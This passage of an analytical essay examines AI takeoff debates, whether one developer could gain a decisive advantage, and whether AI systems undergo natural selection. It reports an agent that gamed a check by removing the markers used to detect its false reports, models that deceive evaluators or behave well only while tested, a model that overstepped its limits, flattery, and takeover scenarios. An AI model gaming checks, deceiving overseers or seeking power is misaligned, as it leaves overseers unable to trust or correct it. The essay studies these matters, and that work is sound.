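| A feature of a product, such as a ship's size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
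| A technical feature, such as the brightness of a light | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| How well a product serves its purpose | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Single features often jumped, while measures closer to what people wanted seldom did, as Christiano's argument implies. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship from the 1850s, was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, some 400 years ahead of one version of the trend. But it ran at a loss for years, and apparently nobody ever filled its holds. The evidence is limited because it covers only six trends, and the researchers had to judge which measure belonged in which group.

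On average, large, clear jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend, or 16% on a logarithmic scale. This is a little above Christiano's guess of 10%, which is to be expected because the trends were chosen for their jumps.

Yudkowsky's best cases involve thresholds. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports that explosives improved from about half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight, over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. A chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so a smaller amount would have been of little use.

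The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly far enough. Grace thinks someone watching rockets improve could have predicted the similar jump that came with long-range missiles. Similarly, an observer who could measure how accurately apes copied one another might have predicted the human leap in culture, even though counting the apes' inventions would have given no sign of it.

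AI progress before 2020 looks smoother than its reputation suggests. AI Impacts looked for jumps equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and found none in the strength of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found no such jump when a neural network won the 2012 image-recognition contest, although it had only two earlier years for comparison. Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as a break in the trend. Shulman noted that DeepMind had spent enormously more on the problem than earlier developers. He had bet on AlphaGo to win, partly because he extrapolated from previous results.

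### Has AI progress jumped since 2024?

The leading score on Epoch AI's index has risen about twice as fast since April 2024 as before. By AI Impacts' definition, this is a change in the rate of progress rather than a jump, because no single model scored far above the trend. Even in the fast stretch from December 2025 to April 2026, the leading score got only about a month ahead of a trend of 15 points per year.

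Ten years is a demanding standard for such a young field. At the current rate of 15 points a year, meeting it would take a jump of 150 points, several times the index's rise since GPT-4. Even a one-year jump would be remarkable.

Scores on single tests have risen more abruptly, as in the jumps in cyber capability that AISI recorded in April 2026. But scores on one test can shoot up while capability rises steadily. Suppose capability rises by one unit every six months in Ho and colleagues' formula, with a slope of 2. A model three units below the test's difficulty scores 0.2%, and its successors score 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. In the middle year, the score rises from 12% to 88%, although capability is improving at the same pace as before.

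But an index that combines many tests could hide a large jump in one ability, and an ability such as doing AI research might matter more than all the rest.

In 2021, Yudkowsky asked Shulman what would make him think Yudkowsky's view of AI progress was right. Shulman named a huge, sudden improvement in automated programming or on problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition. The improvement would have to come from one group's discovery rather than from more computing or data, and the discovery would need a much bigger effect than the transformer had. Yudkowsky agreed that this was much more likely if he was right, though his view didn't require it.

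Reasoning models are the closest match so far to such a jump. They came from a new way of training, and progress sped up most clearly in mathematics and programming. But developers also used more computing power on them, and progress was faster but still gradual, with several companies taking part, which fits Christiano's view better. His test is whether world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, and it can't settle the matter yet because neither doubling has happened.

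Yudkowsky also said in 2021 that he expected sudden improvements in programming or mathematics to become more likely as AI approached the point of no return, but that he wasn't predicting them for the next three years in particular. A sudden improvement from a single discovery would therefore be strong evidence for his view, while several more years of steady progress would be only weak evidence against it.

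## Can one AI developer pull far ahead when others can copy it?

Even a discovery that greatly improves AI might not give one developer a lasting lead, because its rivals may soon use it too. Yudkowsky argued about this with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. Hanson reasoned from economic growth, where people sell, leak and copy new methods, so an inventor keeps only part of the gain. Yudkowsky reasoned from the arrival of human brains, which let people invent things far faster than evolution could produce them and surpass every other animal.

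### A company that keeps its tools to itself

In the posts collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools good for improving one another. It plans to keep the main improvements secret until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

The nearest real example Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make tools that would help people make better tools. Six years later his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and linked text. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team broke up. Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that a good tool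 also needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use such tools.

Hanson then listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Its lead tends to be larger if earlier wins make later ones easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be smaller if firms need supplies from one another, share technical standards or find out what their rivals are doing. He noted that our form of life seems to have wiped out all others on Earth, while success in farming and industry was much more evenly spread. He thought the more even spread was mainly due to information leaking more easily.

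Yudkowsky accepted these factors and added some of his own, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He thought such feedback explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't.

He illustrated it with savings. Someone who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the interest gains the same $500 every year. Someone who has $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest has savings that grow by 4% a year, doubling about every 18 years. Yudkowsky thought chip makers were more like the first saver. He guessed that Intel's engineers, given computers from ten years in the future, would have doubled computing power in about 17 months instead of 18.

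He then supposed that the engineers were themselves programs running on the chips they designed. He called this completely unrealistic and used it only to illustrate the mathematics. The first doubling in speed takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the second takes nine months and the third four and a half. At this rate, all further doublings would happen within 36 months of the start, though physical limits would stop the process before then.

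Suppose a rival follows the same schedule one month behind. For the first 35 months, it is never more than one doubling behind. But three days before the leader's schedule ends, the leader's chips are 256 times as fast as at the start, while the rival's are only 32 times as fast.

This gap opens because the rival can't use the leader's chips. If the leader sold them, the rival's engineers would think just as fast. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had a theory of how quickly growth would speed up, but had not yet addressed how unequal the results would be. Feedback that runs through a whole economy makes everybody grow faster, so one project can win everything only if the feedback stays inside it.

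### Why chimpanzees didn't join in

Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is a dialogue between two observers who have watched the universe since it began but have never seen intelligence. Believer thinks that humans with language will design complicated machines within centuries. Skeptic points out that evolution needs millions of years to do this, and that brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without designing anything like that.

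Skeptic also asks why only humans should take off. Skeptic argues that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with us, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas, and that even if they were worse at everything, both sides would still benefit from trade under the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. A slow worker can be worth hiring if that frees a fast one for more valuable work.

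Believer answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee takes more effort than the chimpanzee's help would save. If an explanation takes an hour and the help saves half an hour, there is no reason to trade. Ricardo's law assumes that the two sides can deal with each other with little effort, which isn't true of humans and chimpanzees. When asked why a few million years of separate evolution should make such a difference, Believer can only suggest possibilities, such as that chimpanzees lack a single part, like one that makes the difference between walking and flying.

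In the comments, Hanson agreed that improvements hardly cross the boundary between species. Early humans had hardly any way to pass their better brains on to chimpanzees. Among humans, though, new methods have also spread by imitation and communication, which has limited how far ahead the first users got. He asked what barrier would stop this from continuing with AI.

Yudkowsky replied that the decisive improvements would be to the AI's own way of thinking. Even if AIs traded such improvements, a person couldn't install a better algorithm in their cortex. That is a good reason to expect AIs to leave humans behind, but Hanson had asked why one AI's innovations wouldn't soon spread to other AIs, and he repeated the question. The chimpanzees in the dialogue could stand for either people or rival AIs, and the argument about communication is much weaker for rival AIs. Yudkowsky said the dialogue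 proved nothing, and that he wrote it to show how absurd human achievements would have sounded beforehand.

### Two ways an intelligence explosion could go

Five years later, Yudkowsky (2013) took up Hanson's question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. If knowledge helps people gain more knowledge, he asked, why doesn't the most advanced country keep getting further ahead? He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was then growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by 3%, because China could easily import knowledge that others had already produced. At those rates, China's economy would double relative to Australia's about every 15 years.

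Early humans moved ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements did not spread to other species. By 2013, Yudkowsky had granted that humans would not have got far ahead if those genes had spread to other primates, even if each improvement in the brain strongly encouraged the next. In 2021, Christiano also treated the lack of copying as essential to the human lead.

Yudkowsky then described two extremes. In a local intelligence explosion, one project improves its AI so quickly that everyone else becomes irrelevant. In a global one, a population of AIs improves together. AI in 2026 has some features of each.

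| Condition | Local extreme | Global extreme | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | AIs differ too much to use one another's improvements | AIs are similar enough to trade them | Nearly all large language models have the same basic design |
| Secrecy | Leading projects publish little | Selling an innovation pays better than hiding it | Leading developers hide many methods but sell access to their models |
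| Number of projects | Few | Very many | Several at the frontier, many others behind them |
| Source of improvement | Mostly the leading AI's changes to itself | Mostly the rest of the field | Several companies, with growing help from AI |
| Small leads | Become enormous near the end | Stay small | Months, for the best released models |

Yudkowsky leaned towards the local extreme, in which one project pulls far ahead of the others, mainly because he expected improvements in thinking to bring very large returns. He imagined a trick that produces superintelligence five seconds after someone finds it, though he didn't consider this plausible. A competitor would be unlikely to find the same trick within those five seconds, and the finder would have no reason to sell it, since using it alone for a few seconds would be worth more than any price. In a less extreme case, a project seven days ahead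 might make its decisive gains within those seven days.

A second, smaller reason was that AI projects in 2013 used many incompatible approaches. This reason is much weaker now that most projects build transformers. Hanson had predicted that successful approaches would crowd out the rest, and Yudkowsky said he respected the argument. Yudkowsky also conceded that chess programs had improved faster once some developers published their code. Together, these points moved him "significantly" towards thinking that the global outcome was "not completely unthinkable".

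Even if companies copied one another perfectly, their AIs could still get far ahead of all humans. Yudkowsky compared humans in a world of trading AIs to the people of a country whose laws keep out foreign investment, which can stay poor indefinitely while other countries grow rich.

### Can a small group beat a large one?

In the 2021 conversation, Christiano gave a second reason why evolution is a poor guide to how power will be divided. Companies can raise huge amounts of money and hire huge numbers of people, and he argued that these large coalitions will systematically beat small ones. Evolution has no equivalent, because early humans couldn't raise capital from other species or hire them. He called this advantage of size the key dynamic for the concentration of power, and criticised the evolutionary analogy for leaving it out.

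Yudkowsky replied that the software industry of 1980 to 2000 should have refuted Christiano's model. Small teams regularly made better programs than Microsoft, he said, and Microsoft tried, not always successfully, to crush them by means other than better technology. He admitted that this was the common wisdom of Usenet, an early network of internet discussion groups. Such upsets had become much rarer, he agreed, but he blamed changes in regulation rather than anything about innovation itself.

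Christiano didn't answer the example. He said he had mostly given up on getting Yudkowsky to predict what his model implied, and would rather compare forecasts. Yudkowsky didn't name any of the small teams, so the claim is a general impression, though a plausible one. Small teams could compete in those years because writing a word processor or a spreadsheet took a few good programmers and a few ordinary computers.

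Frontier AI also requires expensive hardware, which EleutherAI lacked when it tried to replicate GPT-3. OpenAI, the smaller team, overtook Google in language models, but it had a billion dollars from Microsoft before it released GPT-3, so by then it was part of a coalition of the kind Christiano described.

Christiano also argued that hardware limits how much a group can gain from better software. He guessed that a year of software progress is worth a doubling of hardware. At that rate, a small group whose software is two years ahead gets four times as much out of each computer. If it has only a tenth of its rival's computers, it is still less than half as powerful, and it would need a software lead of 3.3 years to catch up.

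This limit is weaker when software improves faster. If software improves by a factor of six a year, which is Ho and colleagues' main estimate, a lead of about 15 months would make up for having a tenth of the hardware. Christiano also allowed that if adding researchers doesn't speed up innovation and some groups write much better software than others, those groups could demand much of the money and influence from the people with the computers.

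The coalition argument gives more reason to doubt that a small group will win by surprise than to doubt that one giant will pull away. If large coalitions always beat small ones, the largest may win more and more, unless others can combine against it or investors deliberately back several. Companies and governments do both, but they may also join the leader.

### Could a slow takeoff still leave one winner?

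A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that someone might get one even in a slow takeoff, which he described as the Industrial Revolution sped up 10 to 100 times. He restated the argument and retracted an important part of it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, 2021).

He reasoned that for much of history, a 30-year lead in technology was probably not enough to take over the world, but that during and after the Industrial Revolution it probably was. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years might be enough. Technology companies often have leads of that size today, so one of them only has to keep its lead for a few years after takeoff begins.

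Kokotajlo thought that a leading AI developer's advantage was more likely to grow than to shrink. A leader can keep its discoveries secret, persuade governments to put legal obstacles in competitors' way, and attract the best staff and most of the investment. A popular product also brings in more data, which makes the product better. He also recognized that spies, hackers and departing employees carry secrets away, and that a company that refuses to sell its innovations loses the income from them.

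No country achieved such dominance during the Industrial Revolution, and Kokotajlo suggested that this was because the leading country's rivals had decades to steal from an entire economy. Britain tried to keep its early industrial machinery from spreading abroad, but people smuggled out drawings and expertise. In a fast-moving AI race, one company would hold the secrets, and rivals would have only a few years or months to get them. Even good spying doesn't remove a lead immediately. The Soviet Union had agents inside the American atomic bomb project and still tested its first bomb four years after the United States.

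Kokotajlo later found that he had mistakenly treated a lead in discoveries as a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 useful ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the leader is a year ahead. If progress becomes ten times as fast for both, the rival gains the same 100 ideas in about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would have to hide 1,000 ideas from its rival.

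He compared the two projects to identical cars speeding up on a motorway slip road. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance still grows slightly, but the time between the cars shrinks dramatically. Discoveries that everyone can use would act like that wind, so keeping a three-year lead through a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

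One reader asked whether the ability to dominate depends on a company's lead in ideas rather than its lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that his model was a bit "janky". If the reader is right, 100 secret ideas are worth about as much at high speed as at low speed, so a company whose lead isn't decisive today won't get a decisive one just because everyone speeds up. It would have to keep a growing share of all new discoveries to itself, or find a few that matter far more than the others.

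Another reader pointed out that espionage, leaks and job changes depend on people, so they may not speed up as much as AI research does. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but didn't know whether it would be enough to make up for the shrinking lead. He still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely than in past technological revolutions. He guessed that a company would probably gain such an advantage if it was doing 30% of the strategically important research when a takeoff lasting several years began.

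Christiano had told Kokotajlo that a major world power could pull ahead and easily win a war, and that this would take less time if progress accelerated. He doubted only that smaller actors, such as companies, could do the same. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He was imagining a company that uses advanced AI for lobbying and activism to gain control of the American government, usually after its own AI systems have taken over the company.

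Nuclear weapons make it harder to gain a decisive advantage over another major power. Two guests interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez argued that even a large lead in AI might not let a country disarm a nuclear opponent, because nobody can rehearse a first strike against the real target. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. If an attack destroyed 95% of an arsenal of 400 warheads, 20 would be left to fire back. The guests thought a cyberattack on the networks that connect leaders to their weapons was perhaps the most plausible way to overcome these obstacles. A lead that bankrupts every competitor could still be far too small to defeat a nuclear power.

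### Seven weeks at the top

So far, the best AI models have not stayed ahead for long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 was first on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times. The median leader in that period held first place for about seven weeks, and the longest-lasting, OpenAI's o1, held it for just over three months.

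These 17 changes in the leading model include cases where a company replaced its own best model. Going by the release dates in Epoch AI's data, only about nine gave the lead to a different company, or about one every three months. Some of the leaders were also so close that measurement error could have decided their order.

The short leads still suggest that none of these models set off the kind of growth Yudkowsky described. A developer whose AI was improving itself much faster than others could follow wouldn't have lost first place within weeks. But Yudkowsky expected that growth to begin at some later point, and even a close race can end once one competitor reaches it. In his example of the engineers running on their own chips, the two rivals looked well matched for 35 months.

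The competition is also narrower than 17 changes of leader suggest. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months (range 4 to 14). Chinese developers can read the same papers as American ones and have developed strong methods of their own. Being able to copy has kept them close to the leaders but has not put them ahead.

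### Models that the public never gets

The index can rank only models that outsiders can test. By autumn 2026, the leading developers were holding back some of their strongest work. OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, according to Axios. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved its planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests. Google at first restricted access to its new Gemini 4 Argon.

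If a developer withholds a model, rivals can't distil it or study its answers for hints about how it was built. They may not even know that an approach works until the developer announces something. Withholding a model blocks the cheapest and most legal ways of copying it, but employees can still change jobs and thieves can still steal the weights. If a company uses a new model internally for six months before selling it, a competitor that depends on distillation starts six months later.

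A company that holds a model back also gives up sales that could pay for computers, which Kokotajlo said is one of the factors that shorten a lead. If it withholds the model because the model behaves badly, it may not be able to give the model much freedom in its own research either. A model that is safe enough to use inside the company but too valuable to sell would extend a lead far more than one that nobody trusts.

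### AI that does AI research

Such a model may be most useful for research on the next one. Christiano expected AI to speed up research years before any takeover, and thought this would attract so much investment that the leaders would have close competitors. Yudkowsky thought the feedback from using AI to improve AI could put one project far ahead of all the others.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised the work. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, and the company has a commercial interest in the result, so the trend is more informative than the exact percentage. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes a less impressive outside test, in which agents worked on two research questions from unpublished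 papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Even if AI's share of research work rises steadily, most of the acceleration comes near the end, when AI takes over the last few tasks that still need people. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. At 50% it would go twice as fast, at 90% ten times and at 99% a hundred times. This fits Yudkowsky's picture of a machine that starts working properly once the final gear is in place. In practice, experiments also need computing time, which would slow research down however many of the researchers were AIs.

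Automated research can widen a lead because the discoveries can stay inside one company. Human researchers spread ideas when they talk to friends, publish papers and move to competitors, but a rival can't hire software that the leader keeps on its own computers. Automated research can also help followers catch up faster if the leader rents out its AI, because competitors can then use it for their own research.

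How far the leader can pull ahead depends heavily on what it sells. Suppose it starts four months of research ahead of its follower, measured at today's speed, and its best internal AI then doubles the leader's research speed for a year.

| What the leader sells | Follower's research speed | Research the follower still has to do after a year | Time the follower needs for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its best AI | 2 times today's | 4 months' worth | 2 months |
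| An older, weaker version | 1.5 times today's | 10 months' worth | Almost 7 months |
| Nothing useful for research | Today's speed | 16 months' worth | 16 months |

In the first case, the follower's lag is halved, as it should be under Kokotajlo's correction when everyone speeds up together. In the last, the lag quadruples within a year, even though the leader only doubles its speed and makes no sudden breakthrough. These figures apply only if the follower gets no help from its own AI or another supplier and can't copy the leader's new discoveries. Several companies now sell models that can do some research, so if the leader stops selling its model, customers may switch to a competitor's. The leader could deprive the whole field of this help only if nobody else had a model nearly as good.

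## Are AI systems themselves under natural selection?

So far we have treated companies as the competitors and AI models as their products. But models also differ, and developers copy and build on some while abandoning others. If we treat the models as the population, natural selection becomes a claim about which kinds of AI spread, regardless of which company is ahead.

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems are under natural selection, and he expects the result to be bad for people.

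### From competing companies to selfish AI

Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. This list is shorter than Yudkowsky's because it covers any selection, including selection too weak or brief to build anything complicated.

Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three conditions for natural selection. Companies, armies and private users want different things, so they adapt models in different ways. A new version resembles the old one because its developer starts from the old model, or at least reuses its design and training data. Customers prefer cheaper or more accurate systems, and rival companies then copy those systems' designs.

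He then asks which traits would help a system spread. Being useful would, but so would seeming useful or being hard to remove. Suppose a company can switch off one of its AI systems in a minute, while another runs its payroll, its stock control and half its correspondence. When the company cuts costs, it will probably drop the first system, even if the second does its work less well and nobody designed it to protect itself.

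Looser rules can also give AI agents a competitive advantage. Hendrycks imagines some companies telling their agents not to break the law, and others telling them not to get caught. Agents with the looser rule can do everything the others can, plus some profitable things that are illegal. If they usually escape punishment, the stricter companies lose business until they relax their rules. Armies face similar pressure from their enemies.

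Hendrycks therefore expects the most widespread systems to deceive people, gain power and resist removal. He calls such behaviour selfish, meaning only that it helps a system spread, often at others' expense. Selfishness in this sense doesn't require intent, just as a liver fluke doesn't intend anything when it makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a cow will eat it.

Hendrycks cites changes in the leading AI methods as evidence that competition already makes AI less safe. Engineers could read the rules that Deep Blue used to beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaZero later learned to play better chess by playing against itself, and large language models have picked up abilities that their developers did not plan. This history shows that developers will give up some understanding of a system to make it perform better, but not that deceptive systems spread faster than honest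 ones, which is the claim his argument most depends on.

He expects many AI systems to improve gradually, rather than one to leave all the others behind overnight. This is closer to Christiano's forecast than to Yudkowsky's. But a close race wouldn't prevent the outcome he fears, which is a change in the whole population of AI systems.

### How imitation becomes inheritance

Meta imitated another company when it replicated GPT-3. This was also a kind of reproduction for the design, because two companies now had it and could build on it. Alchian compared imitation to heredity in 1950, and Hendrycks does the same for AI. Natural selection and corporate copying can therefore be parts of one process, in which copying between firms is a means of inheritance.

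Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example. Google's Chrome attracted users with features such as tabs and support for extensions, while Microsoft's Internet Explorer became known as slow and insecure. Microsoft ended Internet Explorer in 2022 and moved its users to Edge, which is based on the same technology as Chrome. The company stayed in the browser market by copying a competitor, but its own browser design died out.

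Yudkowsky's claim that natural selection is nothing like managers copying each other is therefore true of companies but misleading about AI designs. Faster copying keeps companies close together and lets a single kind of AI spread through all of them sooner. An unwanted trait can spread along with a useful one, as a harmful gene sometimes does when it is next to a beneficial one on a chromosome. For example, a company that distils a rival's model to get its programming skill may also pick up the model's tendency to claim that a program works before testing it.

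The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that copying between companies tangles the lines of descent, so that natural selection "loses traction". This is a good point about whole models, since a model that combines ideas from five companies has no clear parent. But the gene *mcr-1*, which makes bacteria resistant to the antibiotic colistin, spread around the world because it could cross between species, while farmers' use of colistin kept selecting for it. Selection acted on the gene, whichever bacteria carried it, and could act in the same way on a training method that companies copy from one another.

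### Wolves and poodles

Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that Lewontin's conditions hold for poodles as well as for wolves. Dogs vary, inherit their parents' traits and leave different numbers of puppies, but people decide which dogs breed. For many breeds, people have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and the resulting animals are the opposite of selfish. So we can't tell whether AI will be selfish from the fact that it meets the three conditions. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks shows that AI meets a broad definition of natural selection, but draws conclusions that follow only when the selection is blind, meaning that nobody is choosing.

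Boudry and Friederich think AI development so far resembles domestication, because people control AI's reproduction. The developer of GPT-5 decided what to build, test and release. GPT-4 did not produce it by competing with other models in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. They add that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since people also breed fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI to kill.

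Hendrycks anticipated some of this in an appendix, where he argues that people who choose under competitive pressure aren't really free, because they have to pick whatever keeps them in business. He would therefore describe nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection. This part of the disagreement is mostly about words. The factual question is whether competition rewards the traits people want AI to have.

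Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because, as Boudry and Friederich point out, passengers, regulators and courts punish airlines for accidents and security lapses. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed the airline's security failures and contributed to its bankruptcy. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that changed how its engines ran during official emissions tests and sold the cars for about six years before the deception came to light. Competition did nothing to reduce the cars' nitrogen oxide emissions because, unlike a plane crash, they could be hidden from customers.

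AI has traits of both kinds. A model that insults its users will quickly lose them, but one that flatters them may gain more. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that agreed with users far too readily. OpenAI said that people who tried it before release had seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt that something was off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, acting as a breeder would against a trait that users' approval had favored.

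Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* (2026) that language models don't deceive in the biological sense, because nothing about a deployed model's future depends on whether it deceives anyone. That is usually true of a single conversation, but when developers use people's ratings to choose between versions of a model, misleading the raters can help a version get chosen.

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026) models selection among AIs that design their own successors. Biologists usually represent mutation as a random walk, but Harris uses a branching tree of possible designs. He finds that if deceiving human evaluators adds to the reproductive success an AI gets from its real capability, selection favours both capability and deception.

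Suppose one new version is two points more capable than the current model. Another is one point more capable, but its polished answers make evaluators overrate it by three points. The evaluators will choose the second version because it seems four points better. They would choose the first if their test measured only capability. Harris suggests using purely objective criteria for this reason. Such criteria are practical for programming, where a computer can run the code, but much harder to apply to legal advice or to how a model behaves when nobody is checking.

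### What a developer's tests can miss

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model overstepped its limits in internal tests. This is an example of a developer selecting against unwanted behaviour. OpenAI gave up a planned October release in a crowded market, so competition does not always overcome a developer's caution.

But a test can select only against behaviour that appears in it. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in 10,000 tasks. If its developer tests it on 1,000 tasks, there is a 90% chance that the failure will not appear. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will fail disastrously about 100 times a day.

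In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels stress such rare failures and say that people can evaluate complex AI only "phenotypically", that is, by what it does. Boudry answers that this was true of all breeding until recently, since dog breeders knew nothing about genes. But he and Friederich also mention that potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous plants by accident. Breeders who can't see the mechanism may get a trait they didn't select for, and may discover it only when the product is used.

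A model might also behave well only while its developer is testing it. Hendrycks compares this with human aggression, which societies have punished for thousands of generations without eliminating it. He cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who explains that aggressive people hold back when they would be caught, and so still pass their tendencies on to their children. An AI that could recognise a test might pass it by holding back too. Its behaviour could also change after release, as it gains experience or power.

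Boudry and Friederich reply that a model would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain how selfishness arose. For natural selection to produce selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers ever responding effectively, and Boudry and Friederich see no compelling reason to expect that. This is a strong reply to the idea that selection would slowly build a scheming AI. But harmful behaviour can survive selection without scheming. If a company tests its model only in English, training may remove a fault in English but leave it in Turkish.

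Shelving a model doesn't necessarily end its lineage. OpenAI still has the methods and data that produced GPT-6.1 Astra and can use them in the next model. If it retrains the model until it passes the same tests, the new version may have learned to respect its limits in general, or only in situations like the tests. OpenAI's decision also doesn't bind its competitors, who may release a similar model without finding the fault.

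### Do models meet the conditions for cumulative selection?

Hendrycks's three conditions are enough for a trait to become more common. To build a complicated trait step by step, selection also needs accurate copying, many generations, and a steady link between a trait and how well it spreads. Companies did not meet most of these requirements. The table applies the same requirements to AI models as developers now produce them, and to hypothetical models that copy themselves without human control.

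| Condition | Models that developers train and release | AI that copies itself without human control |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate copying | Yes for a model's weights, but a model trained from scratch inherits only methods and data | Yes |
| Variation that descendants inherit | Yes, though people choose most of the changes | Only if the copies change themselves |
| Many generations | No, with six numbered GPT generations in eight years and at most about 40 in open-weight family trees | Possibly, if copying is quick and computers are available |
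| Steady link between trait and spread | Weak for many traits, because tests and customers change, but stronger for seeming useful | Strong for avoiding deletion and obtaining computing power |

Yudkowsky denies that corporations evolve mainly because they inherit traits too inaccurately. That objection doesn't apply to AI models, which inherit far more accurately. But selection can't act on copies that are all identical, as he pointed out for encrypted nanodevices. Boudry and Friederich note that the same is true of most computer viruses. Variation in AI must come from something other than copying errors, and at present it comes mainly from developers.

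The small number of generations is the biggest obstacle. Suppose 1% of models have a hidden trait that helps them spread 3% faster per generation. 1.2% of models would have it after six generations, and 3.2% after 40. At that rate, selection couldn't produce anything like an animal's drive to survive, which depends on many parts working together.

If the trait instead doubled a model's rate of spread, 39% of models would have it after six generations. Selection by people can easily be that strong, since a developer may train several versions and keep only one. So a simple trait with a large advantage, such as flattery, could spread within a few product cycles.

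### Evolution without a breeder

Boudry and Friederich accept that selfish AI would probably evolve under some conditions. AI systems would have to copy themselves without human supervision, differ in ways that their copies inherit, and compete for resources such as computing time and money over many generations. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", the term for domestic animals that escape and breed on their own.

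Researchers have seen something like natural selection among computer programs on a small scale. In the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a simulated world in which short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Ray introduced random errors but did not choose which programs survived. He started with a program 80 instructions long, and parasites of 45 instructions soon evolved. They saved space by using other programs' copying instructions. Other programs then evolved resistance, and some exploited the parasites in turn. The programs had no intelligence, so selfish behaviour in Hendrycks's sense doesn't require it.

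A more recent experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang et al., 2025), is closer to current AI development. The system chooses a programming agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests that version on programming problems. It adds working versions to the archive, where they can become parents of later versions. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, rose from 20% to 50%.

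Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in *PNAS* in April 2026 that "evolvable AI", meaning AI that can undergo Darwinian evolution, may soon emerge, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports. They distinguish a breeder scenario, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, where selection arises without anyone directing it. They see work like the Darwin Gödel Machine as edging towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), disagrees because people chose the programming tests that determine which agents have descendants.

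Boudry is right that this is breeding, but the experiment also shows how breeding can go wrong. In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues rewarded agents for no longer falsely reporting that they had used software tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect false reports. The researchers discovered this because the archive records every change, but someone looking only at the scores would have selected the agent that hid the fault.

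Müller and his co-authors object that comparing AI with farm animals is too reassuring. Farmers select for traits like milk yield or the size of a corn cob, which don't affect how easily farmers can control the animal or plant. Developers select AI for intelligence, and people can control other species because they are more intelligent. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed people at chess without becoming any harder to control. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, so it provides little evidence about whether people could control an agent that can write software and use the internet.

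They also argue that nobody controls all the breeding. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, hobbyists, competitors and criminals can each select for what they want, even if the developer selected for obedience. Boudry replies that medieval farmers and dog owners didn't coordinate either, and that many breeders with different aims should produce many kinds of AI rather than one selfish kind. This reply makes sense for traits on which users disagree, but is less reassuring about traits that nearly every user rewards, such as seeming helpful.

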